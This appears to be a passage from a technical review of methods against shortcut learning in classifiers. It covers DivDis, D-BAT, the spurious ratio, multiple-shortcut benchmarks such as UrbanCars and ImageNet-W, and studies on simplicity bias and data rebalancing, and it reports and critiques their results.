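The reweighting methods, Just Train Twice and GroupDRO, had no conflicting examples to give more weight to, and Lee and colleagues expected them to fail. In a fairer comparison, choosing between two independently trained models with the same kind of labels gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so the labels alone don't explain the gain. In another, on the Camelyon17 tissue images, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also use unlabelled images.

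The advantage is smaller when the training set contains some conflicting examples. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached 85.6% and Just Train Twice 86.7%, both tuned for the worst combination. On ordinary CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% and Just Train Twice 81.1%. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++.

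Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a shortcut that occurs naturally in chest X-rays. Many scans labelled as showing a collapsed lung include a drain, which doctors insert to treat it, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. The team selected the unlabelled scans so that half showed a drain. Selecting scans this way requires knowing about the shortcut and identifying it in each scan.

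### Picking a head with a few labels

To choose between the heads, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, label the top 16, and keep the head that gets the most right. When two heads disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one is right, so labelling the image shows which. On the collages of a digit and a vehicle, one label was enough when images were chosen this way, compared with about 32 when they were chosen at random. A person can also choose a head without labels by looking at heat maps of what each head uses.

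The usual way to choose images for labelling is to pick those a model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the data contain spurious correlations, because a model that has learned the shortcut is confident about its mistakes. Disagreement between heads can still reveal these mistakes.

For randomly chosen images, Lee and colleagues prove that

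m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads and a 5% risk of a wrong choice, this cautious formula gives 36 labels if the gap is 50 percentage points and 3,506 if it is 5.

### Results for D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of models and reported results for the better model in each pair. For unlabelled data, they used either images from the test conditions or related images from elsewhere.

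| Data | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from test conditions | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (standard: 27.1%) |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% (standard: 51.7%) |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

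Office-Home contains 65 kinds of household and office items in four visual styles. In the test with digits and vehicles, the "other" unlabelled images paired digits with subjects such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks, and most of the gain disappeared. Unlabelled images help less if they don't vary in the feature that the second model is supposed to find.

The team chose the better model by its accuracy on labelled validation images. In the tests with planted shortcuts, the shortcut appeared at random in those images, so D-BAT also relied on labels from the changed conditions.

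On Camelyon17, the best value of α was one millionth. A very small weight makes sense because the first model classifies about 80% of the new hospital's images correctly, so a second model that always disagreed with it would get about 80% wrong. But it is surprising that such a light penalty produced a gain of nearly 13 points.

### The spurious ratio

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues examined both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). They define the *spurious ratio* as the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. It is 1 in a training set with no conflicting examples. In the unlabelled data, it is 0 if the shortcut is always wrong and 0.5 if a two-class shortcut is unrelated to the label. The four examples above have a ratio of 0.5, and the two that remain after removing (0, 0) and (1, 1) have a ratio of 0.

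For their proof, Benoit and colleagues used points in a square and classifiers that separate them with a straight line through the centre. The intended rule is a vertical line and the shortcut is a horizontal one. The training points fill the top left and bottom right quarters, where both rules give the same answers. They also used a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence, to match D-BAT. If the first model has learned the shortcut, the second model depends on the ratio:

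| Spurious ratio of unlabelled points | D-BAT's second model | DivDis's second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intended rule | Diagonal line |
| 0.5 | Shortcut with answers reversed | Intended rule |

Between these values, the DivDis line turns gradually, from 45 degrees at a ratio of 0 to about 56 degrees at 0.25 and 90 degrees at 0.5. If points were spread evenly over the square, these lines would classify 75%, 83% and 100% of them correctly.

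The proof for D-BAT covers only a ratio of 0 and assumes completely confident models, for which a single agreement makes the penalty infinite. In practice the penalty is finite, so the training labels can outweigh it. This probably explains why D-BAT reached 94.8% on digits and clothing in its original paper, where the unlabelled images had random digits and therefore a ratio of 0.5.

Benoit and colleagues then varied the ratio on collages of a digit and a vehicle and tested on collages where the two were unrelated. D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other ratios, accuracy was up to 30 points lower. These experiments used a heavy disagreement penalty, with α = 5 for D-BAT, but the pattern remained when the researchers chose the best α separately for each ratio. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance because the unlabelled collages no longer distinguished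 the digit from the vehicle.

The effect was much weaker on photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour and gender was the shortcut. The figures are average accuracies.

| Spurious ratio | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but it scored less than two points lower at the ratio predicted to suit the other method. At a ratio of 0, where D-BAT should have the advantage, the two methods performed equally well. The larger loss came at a ratio of 1, where the unlabelled photographs contained no conflicts. The 30-point drop is therefore best read as an example of what can happen when a shortcut is extreme and planted.

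### Architecture and pretraining

In the audit's next test, Benoit and colleagues kept the data fixed and compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, using ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In the table, the Waterbirds figures are for the worst combination of bird and background, with no conflicting examples in training, and the Office-Home figures are averages. "Standard" is D-BAT's first model, and the DivDis figure is for the better of two heads.

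| Network | Waterbirds: standard | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT, no pretraining | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
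| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, masked images (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

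The gap between the best and second-best network ranges from about 10 points (D-BAT on Waterbirds) to 21 (DivDis on Waterbirds). Random guessing would score 50% on every combination in Waterbirds, and only three of the ten networks beat that with D-BAT and only one with DivDis. The one that did with DivDis was the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, the kind of network the original papers used on Waterbirds.

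The Waterbirds results are better evidence than the Office-Home results that how well disagreement training works depends on the network. On Waterbirds, the two networks pretrained on ImageNet labels scored within three points of each other with standard training, but almost 48 points apart with DivDis. On Office-Home, much of the variation between networks already appears in the standard models. D-BAT improved the best standard model by only 3.3 points, and DivDis scored below the standard model for seven of the ten networks.

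ImageNet accuracy did not help in choosing a network. The masked-image transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was far from the best on either data set in the audit. Some scores also depend on how the audit ran the methods. DivDis reached 82.4% on Waterbirds in its original paper but 70.5% in the audit by Benoit and colleagues, which used a different build of the data set and switched off DivDis's random changes to the training images.

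### More models

Training more than two models might find the intended rule when a pair misses it. Benoit and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of models from two to five, using the second-best network for each method and data set. D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1% on Waterbirds and rose from 61.9% to 62.6% on Office-Home. DivDis varied between 48.4% and 51.7% on Waterbirds and fell from 55.9% to 53.1% on Office-Home. With 64 heads, DivDis did even worse, possibly because averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to minimise.

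Extra heads did help when there were more planted features to find. On four-part collages, Lee and colleagues raised accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% with two heads to 75.1% with four. Pagliardini and colleagues also report that larger D-BAT collections outperform ordinary ones when the models vote. This result is compatible with the audit, because a vote can improve even when the best single model does not.

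### Matching the data to the network

The spurious ratio is defined for a particular shortcut, and different networks may learn different shortcuts from the same images. The same unlabelled data can therefore suit one network but not another.

Benoit and colleagues built an example from CIFAR-10, dividing its ten classes into two groups of five as the intended task. They took two other ways of dividing the images, one that a fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. In the training set, they kept only images on which all three divisions agree. They then made two unlabelled sets and trained D-BAT with each network:

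| Unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0 for the fully connected network's shortcut, 0.5 for the ResNet's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Ratio 0.5 for the fully connected network's shortcut, 0 for the ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing only the unlabelled images reversed which network performed better. The researchers designed the data to produce this reversal, so it shows that performance can depend strongly on the unlabelled images, but not how often it does. The researchers did not run the experiment with DivDis, whose heads train together and have no fixed first shortcut.

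### Why a different rule need not be a useful one

A flexible network can fit the training images and still give almost any set of answers to new ones. With two classes and N new images, there are 2ᴺ possible sets of answers, and most of those that differ from the shortcut's answers are unrelated to the intended feature.

Benoit and colleagues prove that a large collection of models can satisfy the demand for diversity even if none of them beats guessing. For N images, there are 2N − 1 sets of answers such that any two agree on at most half the images and none is right on more than half. For example, if the correct answers for four images are 0110, the seven sets 0000, 1111, 0011, 1100, 0101, 1010 and 1001 meet both conditions.

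Real networks learn some rules more readily than others, so the sets they arrive at aren't random. To measure this bias, Benoit and colleagues trained two networks from different starting weights on the same labels and counted how often they agreed on new images. On a CIFAR-10 task with a planted shortcut, the two networks agreed 83% of the time when trained on the correct labels, 63% when trained on random labels, and 82% and 81% when trained on labels produced by D-BAT's and DivDis's models. D-BAT and DivDis had therefore found regular, learnable rules, but those rules agreed with the correct labels on only 60.1% and 57.3% of the test images.

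Pretraining can change which learnable rule the models find. On Waterbirds, DivDis scored 28.9% on the worst combination of bird type and background with an untrained ResNet-50 and 81.3% with a pretrained one, although both produced labels that networks could learn consistently.

Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way the second model can disagree with the first without learning anything useful. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the training images, the second model can use the shortcut on the training images and reverse it on the unlabelled ones. This would be easy with hospital X-rays, because a network can readily tell which hospital each one came from.

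### What a user would need to know

To choose between the penalties, a user needs to know roughly how often the shortcut works in the unlabelled data. If the first model relies only on the shortcut, the spurious ratio is that model's accuracy on those images. Labelling a random sample of 100 images would give an estimate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. On natural data the estimate is harder to interpret, because the first model usually uses a mixture of features and also makes ordinary mistakes.

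Benoit and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to combine the two penalties, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. Collecting such data requires knowing the shortcut, as in the test with chest drains.

The user also needs a network that can readily learn the intended feature, and the audit found no way to find one other than trying several. Lee and colleagues report that the weights of the DivDis penalties can be tuned using only labelled data like the training set, because accuracy on that data rose and fell with accuracy in the new conditions. They did not show that this holds across different networks. Comparing networks would require more labels from the new conditions than the 16 that DivDis uses to choose between two heads.

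### Later proposals

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several losses used to make models disagree are not Bayes consistent, so minimising them may not maximise disagreement. The paper proposes a replacement loss and names D-BAT among the methods that could benefit. Maximising disagreement more reliably would not by itself help at a spurious ratio of 0.5, where maximum disagreement is the wrong goal.

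*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) defines a set of plausible test distributions and trains one model for the worst of them, instead of training models to disagree. In tests with strong spurious correlations and very little unlabelled data from the test conditions, it improved accuracy over standard training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on coloured digits. The method requires choosing which distributions count as plausible, rather than choosing a disagreement penalty.

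Researchers have also changed what the models disagree about. *DIVE* (2024) trains models to classify graphs (networks of linked items) and pushes them to focus on different parts of each graph. It came first in 14 of 15 comparisons among methods that don't need labels showing where the data came from. As one model concentrated on the spurious part, its F1 score for finding the relevant part fell to 0.1.

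Another option is to make the unlabelled images from the training images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each training image with a probability of 0.3, then trains several heads to classify the sharp images correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. The aim is to recognise unfamiliar satellite images, not to avoid shortcuts. Blurring would be a poor substitute for examples in which the simple and harder features conflict, because a blurred photo of a cow on grass still contains both the cow and the grass.

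## When the simple feature is right, or is one shortcut among several

Most of the methods so far assume that the training data contain one unwanted feature, and that it is the simplest. But photographs usually contain several shortcuts, so a network that loses one may rely more on another. The simplest feature may also be the one that predicts best on data from elsewhere, in which case removing it pushes the network towards a worse feature.

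### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a data set called UrbanCars to study the first problem. (The title refers to an arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.) Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks.

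The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, as with an alley behind a sedan. The second object also matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, as with a cow beside a truck. The two matches are independent, so there are four kinds of image. The counts below are calculated from the total of 8,000 training images given in the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*.

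| Background | Second object | Share of training images | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 380 |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 380 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 20 |

Benchmarks with one shortcut usually report accuracy on the worst combination, which here is the last row. That accuracy alone can't show whether a method has made the network rely less on one shortcut but more on the other. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps: how far accuracy drops below the in-distribution average when only the background conflicts, when only the object conflicts, and when both do.

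Li and colleagues compared standard training with methods that require different amounts of information about the shortcuts. Some require none, some require the types of shortcut, and some require a shortcut label for every image. Others, such as Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, try to estimate those labels. They conclude that many of these methods, including ones designed against shortcuts, reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other.

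### A watermark in ImageNet

The same team found a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. Many ImageNet training photographs in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters that names a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has this watermark, and a standard ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

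Li and colleagues tested for this by putting a similar transparent watermark on every validation image, and called the result ImageNet-W. The table shows some of the networks they tested.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
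| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/32, standard training | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, no training on ImageNet | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| Average of all networks tested | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

Every network, including CLIP, recognised cartons better when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found watermarked pictures of cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, so CLIP probably learned the shortcut from its larger data set.

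The drop in accuracy over all classes is harder to interpret. For the standard ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points, much less than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy, so most of the new mistakes must have been predictions of other classes, perhaps because the watermark covers the middle of the picture.

The row for stylised images is, on its own, weak evidence that a network can trade one shortcut for another. This network trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which makes texture a poor guide to an object's class. The gain on cartons rose from 40 points to 52, so the network relied on the watermark more when looking at cartons. But the scores move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 carton images, so the difference is about six images. Across all classes, the watermark did less damage than before.

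### How removing one shortcut exposes another

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives the conditions for the trade-off in a linear model. If a feature agrees with the label in a share q of the training examples, independently of the other features, logistic regression with unlimited data gives it a weight of log(q/(1 − q)). The weight is 2.94 for a feature that is right 95% of the time and 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time. Removing a feature sets its weight to zero.

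The table below uses the UrbanCars proportions. It assumes that the car's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time, and that it does so in all the test images shown. The table adds up the votes for the right label, so a negative total means a wrong answer.

| Test image | Nothing removed | Background removed | Both shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
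| Only the background conflicts | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both conflict | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Before the background is removed, the classifier correctly labels a sedan in an alley with a cow beside it, because the alley and the cow cancel out and the label depends on the car. Without the background, the cow outweighs the car and the label is wrong, even though the classifier gives the cow no more weight than before. The error comes from losing the alley, a second shortcut that happened to favor the right label.

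The worst row improves from −3.69 to −0.75, but its answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst combination, even when it makes other combinations worse. Someone who looked only at that accuracy would see no change here and miss the harm in the third row.

Removing some of the shortcuts is enough when the intended feature's vote exceeds the combined votes of the shortcuts that remain. For example, if the car's shape were right 99% of the time, its vote would be 4.60, more than the object's 2.94, so removing only the background would fix all four rows.

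Alavi tested the predictions by fitting logistic regression to finite samples, and accuracy changed in the predicted direction in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. But when the shortcut was randomised in only half the training inputs, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the partly removed shortcut kept some of its weight. Alavi also reports that accuracy changed in the predicted directions in deep networks trained on images with planted shortcuts. However, real shortcuts are rarely independent, and networks don't simply add up votes. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method against multiple shortcuts in transformers (the type of network behind most language models), describes the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

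### Removing several shortcuts together

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, starts from a list of known shortcuts. For each one, they choose an image change that disrupts it, such as style transfer for texture, a new background, or an added watermark. They train a separate last layer for each kind of change and another for unchanged images, all on top of the same feature extractor, and combine the layers' predictions. The method requires knowing the types of shortcut but not labeling them in each image, so it can be used on ImageNet.

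Li and colleagues describe their method as the first to reduce several shortcuts jointly without strengthening others. It can't be expected to deal with a shortcut missing from the list of shortcuts it targets. They argue that handling an unknown number of unknown shortcuts is impossible without further assumptions.

Alavi tries to shorten the list a user must supply. His procedure, PEEL, applies candidate edits to the images and measures how much each edit changes the classifier's score. It then retrains the classifier on edited images and repeats the search until no edit has more effect than edits known to be irrelevant. One version also generates the candidate edits by comparing images the classifier gets wrong with images it classifies confidently.

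On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this version beat methods that use group labels when it had a library of the exact edits that fit each benchmark. However, such a library already contains a good deal of information about the shortcuts. With edits made by an image generator, this version did worse, but it still improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks.

Generated edits also bring errors of their own. If an edit accidentally changes the car as well as the background but the image keeps its old label, the classifier learns that cars are unreliable. Let p be how often the intended feature is right, R the sum of the remaining shortcuts' votes, and σ the logistic function. Every combination in Alavi's model stays correct as long as the share of faulty edits is below

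(p − σ(R))/(2p − 1)

With p = 0.99 and one remaining shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 4%. It rises to 50% once no shortcut remains. When the training data contain no noise, a single faulty edit can be enough to cause failure. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such edit drove accuracy on the worst combination to zero after 873 training steps.

Any test of these methods covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this limitation of the usual evaluation, in which a model can score well by avoiding a known shortcut even if it has switched to an unknown one.

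### When the removed feature was useful

Removing shortcuts lowers accuracy on data like the training set, even when the removal works as intended. In the car illustration, a classifier that uses all three features is right on 98.8% of such images. Accuracy falls to 95% without the background and to 90% without either shortcut. The removal protects the classifier if backgrounds and objects become misleading, but if they stay as informative as they were, the user loses almost nine points of accuracy with no benefit.

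Removal can also hurt when the feature doesn't affect the right answer but is correlated with features that do. Suppose a house's value is y = a + b, where a is its size and b its condition, both measured from the average. The length of the advertisement, s, doesn't affect the value, but agents write longer advertisements for better houses, so s = a + b. All the houses in the training set are in average condition, so b = 0.

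Many linear rules fit these data perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, finds the one with the shortest weight vector. Without s, that rule predicts a, so it misses the effect of condition and its error on a new house is b. With s, the rule gives size and advertisement equal weight and predicts a/2 + s/2 = a + b/2, so its error is b/2. Removing s therefore doubles the error, even though s has no effect on the value.

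If agents instead wrote longer advertisements for run-down houses, so that s = a − b, the rule would predict a − b/2. The error would grow to 1.5b, and removing s would help. The training set is the same in both cases because b is always zero in it, so deciding whether to remove s requires knowing how s behaves on other houses. A user needs the same kind of knowledge to choose between the learned activation functions of *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, which could steer a network towards either half of a collage.

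### Simplicity as the cost of a description

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask when a network should be expected to move from a simple feature to a complex one. They treat training as compression. Imagine sending somebody the labels of N images that this person already has. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels and then the corrections needed where the rule errs or is unsure. The total cost in bits is

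L(rule) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x)

where L(rule) is the length of the rule and p(y|x) is the probability the rule gives to the correct label y of image x. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of images. The theory assumes that a network ends up with the rule that has the lowest total.

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. If each rule's confidence matches its accuracy, the corrections take 0.469 bits per image for the shortcut and 0.081 for the intended rule. The intended rule saves 0.388 bits per image but takes 990 more bits to describe, so its total, including corrections, is smaller only when there are more than 990/0.388, or about 2,550, images.

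The switching point depends strongly on how often the shortcut fails in training:

| Shortcut's accuracy in training | Images needed before the intended rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,080 |
| 90% | about 2,550 |
| 95% | about 4,820 |
| 98% | about 16,300 |
| 99% or more | never |

A shortcut that is never wrong takes 10 bits in total, however many images there are, so more data of the same kind never helps. This is the case in BAR, where every training image shows an action in its usual setting.

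### A test with digits, colours and pixel strips

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training a network to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest. In one experiment, the digit always gave the right label, and colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. The theory predicts that a network trained on few images will use colour and that one trained on many will use the digit.

In a second experiment, the digit was both the simple feature and the one that remained predictive. It matched the label only 85% of the time, because the researchers had reversed some labels. Each image also had a strip of 32 black or white pixels down its right edge. The strip came from one of two banks of 50 random patterns, and the bank determined which colour went with which label. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could predict every label by combining the strip with the colour. The theory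 predicts that networks will use the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data and stop using it when trained on a large amount.

To estimate how long a rule is, the team trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They added up each network's extra loss on new examples before it learned the feature. A rule counts as simple if a network needs few examples to learn it.

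The networks switched features at about the predicted points. Over a range of noise levels and numbers of strip patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Because networks can use a mixture of two features, the switch was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one.

That correlation makes the prediction look more independent of the outcome than it is. The team measured how hard each feature is to learn using the same kind of network whose choice they wanted to predict, so a feature that is easy to learn alone should also be learned first alongside others. But besides ranking features, the theory predicts how many examples the change will take. The test covered only small fully connected networks and features that are easy to separate. Estimating how hard the features are to learn requires training a network from scratch many times, which would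 take a great deal of computation for larger models.

The second experiment shows a risk of feature removal. With a moderate amount of data, a method that erases whatever a network learns first would erase the digit and make the network rely on the strips. Marty and colleagues note that limiting the training data can protect the simpler rule in such a case. Adding data helps up to one point and starts to do harm beyond another, but a user can't locate those points without knowing which features will stay reliable.

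The theory may also explain the feature sieve's weak result on the vehicles in the collages. Learning the vehicle doesn't reduce the corrections needed until the digit has been erased. The network then has to learn the whole of a harder rule while the erasing steps continue. Pretraining should leave less to learn, because a pretrained network already contains part of the harder rule.

### Changing the mix of examples

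A trainer can keep a feature, in case it is useful, and instead change how often it conflicts with the label or how much weight the conflicting examples get. By the calculation above, lowering a shortcut's accuracy in training from 90% to 50% would cut the data needed for the intended rule by more than half. Balancing the data this way is standard advice.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case in which removing a simple feature backfires. They trained small transformers on 16,384 sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The models were meant to learn whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied the share of training sequences in which the shortcut gave the right answer, then tested the models on sequences in which it was always wrong.

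The table shows how many of 30 runs, each starting from different random weights, reached 100% on that test. An attention head is the part of a transformer that selects which items in a sequence to combine.

| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
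| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A network that reversed the shortcut would also score 100% on this test. The two-layer networks at 90% didn't do this; their average accuracy on sequences where the shortcut works was still about 99% at the end of training.

Chou and Hoang attribute the result to *shortcut saturation*. When the shortcut is usually right, the network quickly learns it and becomes confident about the sequences that fit. The loss on those sequences approaches zero, so they hardly affect the weights. The conflicting sequences still have a high loss and supply most of the remaining gradient, which pushes a network with enough capacity towards learning the sum. This saturation doesn't happen at 50% because no strong shortcut forms.

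The gradient measurements support this only in part. When the shortcut was right in 90% of the training data, the gradient from conflicting sequences was 16.8 times as large as that from the others in two-layer, two-head networks. But it was also 8.8 times as large in one-layer, one-head networks, which never stopped relying on the shortcut.

A network that has settled on the shortcut with 90% confidence should have a ratio near nine. Each sequence that fits the shortcut then pulls with a strength of 0.1 and each conflicting one with 0.9. Nine times as many sequences fit, so the total pulls cancel. A large ratio therefore doesn't show by itself that the network is leaving the shortcut. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their analyses establish correlations and that direct interventions remain to be done.

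The shortcut in this task may also teach the network something it needs. To use the shortcut, a network has to represent whether a number is odd or even, and the sum depends on that property of all five numbers. The attention heads already represented odd and even fairly well when the shortcut was at its strongest. If this is why imbalance helped, the benefit wouldn't carry over to a hospital tag on an X-ray, which teaches a network nothing about pneumonia.

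Several of their other results limit the finding:

- With smaller numbers, from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs even at 50%, so imbalance wasn't needed on an easier task.
- When the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three and the shortcut used the largest number, the best two-layer network succeeded in 27% of runs, while a one-layer network reached 50%.
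- A run counted as a success if it reached 100% at any of the checks during training. With stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 21 of 30 runs did so at a shortcut accuracy of 90%, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

Because of that last point, a user would need test data from the changed conditions to know when to stop. Imbalance also can't be increased without limit, because at a shortcut accuracy of 100% there are no conflicting examples left, so no gradient favours the intended rule over the shortcut. The highest value in this experiment was 90%, which still left about 1,640 conflicting sequences.

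These results seem to contradict the compression theory, which predicts that the intended rule becomes preferable sooner when the shortcut is less accurate. Both can be right if the sum was the rule that best compressed the data at 50% but training failed to find it. The theory compares how well finished rules compress the data and doesn't model how hard it is for gradient descent to reach them.

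### Repeating hard examples in language-model training

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) change the mix of training data for language models. They began with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. For a simplified transformer, they prove that early in training SAM learns different features at more even speeds than ordinary gradient descent does, which they interpret as a weaker simplicity bias. But a version of SAM for language models took about six times as long as the usual optimiser and used twice the memory.

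Their substitute method, which takes less compute, repeats difficult examples. They briefly trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions and recorded each problem's loss at five points during training. They then split the problems into two clusters by how their loss changed. About 38% fell into the higher-loss cluster, and the team added extra copies of these problems to a larger model's training set. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

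| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Hard examples repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.5% | 58.0% |

The gain of "up to 18%" in the paper's abstract is relative and refers to Gemma, which rose 3.2 points from a low starting value. The other gains are between 1.2 and 1.8 points. The Phi-2 figure closely matches a separate result for examples selected as hard using Phi-2 itself. With examples selected using Pythia, Phi-2 averaged 57.3% over repeated runs, a gain of only 0.8 points.

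Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Repeating the same number of random examples left the averages for Qwen and Llama almost unchanged, at 54.2% and 28.3%, and repeating easy ones lowered them to 53.0% and 26.6%. But the benefit varied by benchmark. Phi-2 improved from 60.7% to 65.7% on one and fell from 60.2% to 58.0% on another. The team also used the average benchmark score to choose which checkpoint to report, so the test data influenced all the results.

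Repeating hard problems improves average accuracy on these mathematics benchmarks, but none of them contains a known shortcut, so the models may have improved for reasons other than a weaker simplicity bias. A test with a planted cue, or a measurement of which features the models used before and after the repetition, would help separate the explanations.

It is also unclear what a high loss identifies. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that difficulty scores mostly measure whether an example has the shortcut. In their model, the spurious feature has strength βₛ, the intended feature has strength β_c, and the shortcut is right in a share α of the examples. If

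βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

then, early in training, every example that fits the shortcut has an expected loss below log 2 and every conflicting one has an expected loss above it, however clear the intended feature is. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended one.

This helps a trainer find conflicting examples, but it also means that an ordinary photograph of a waterbird on land can count as harder than a badly blurred one on water. Fazla and Hashemi therefore score the two kinds of difficulty separately. They train one network to be biased by giving more weight to the images it already classifies best, then train a second network to learn what the first one misses. Standard training on the 10% of Waterbirds images selected with these scores raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 11.33%.

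The mathematics data come from 13 collections with different formats and solution styles, so a high loss could likewise reflect an unusual format more than difficult reasoning. Repeating the high-loss problems would then teach the model the rarer formats, which could raise benchmark scores without changing which features the model uses to solve a problem.
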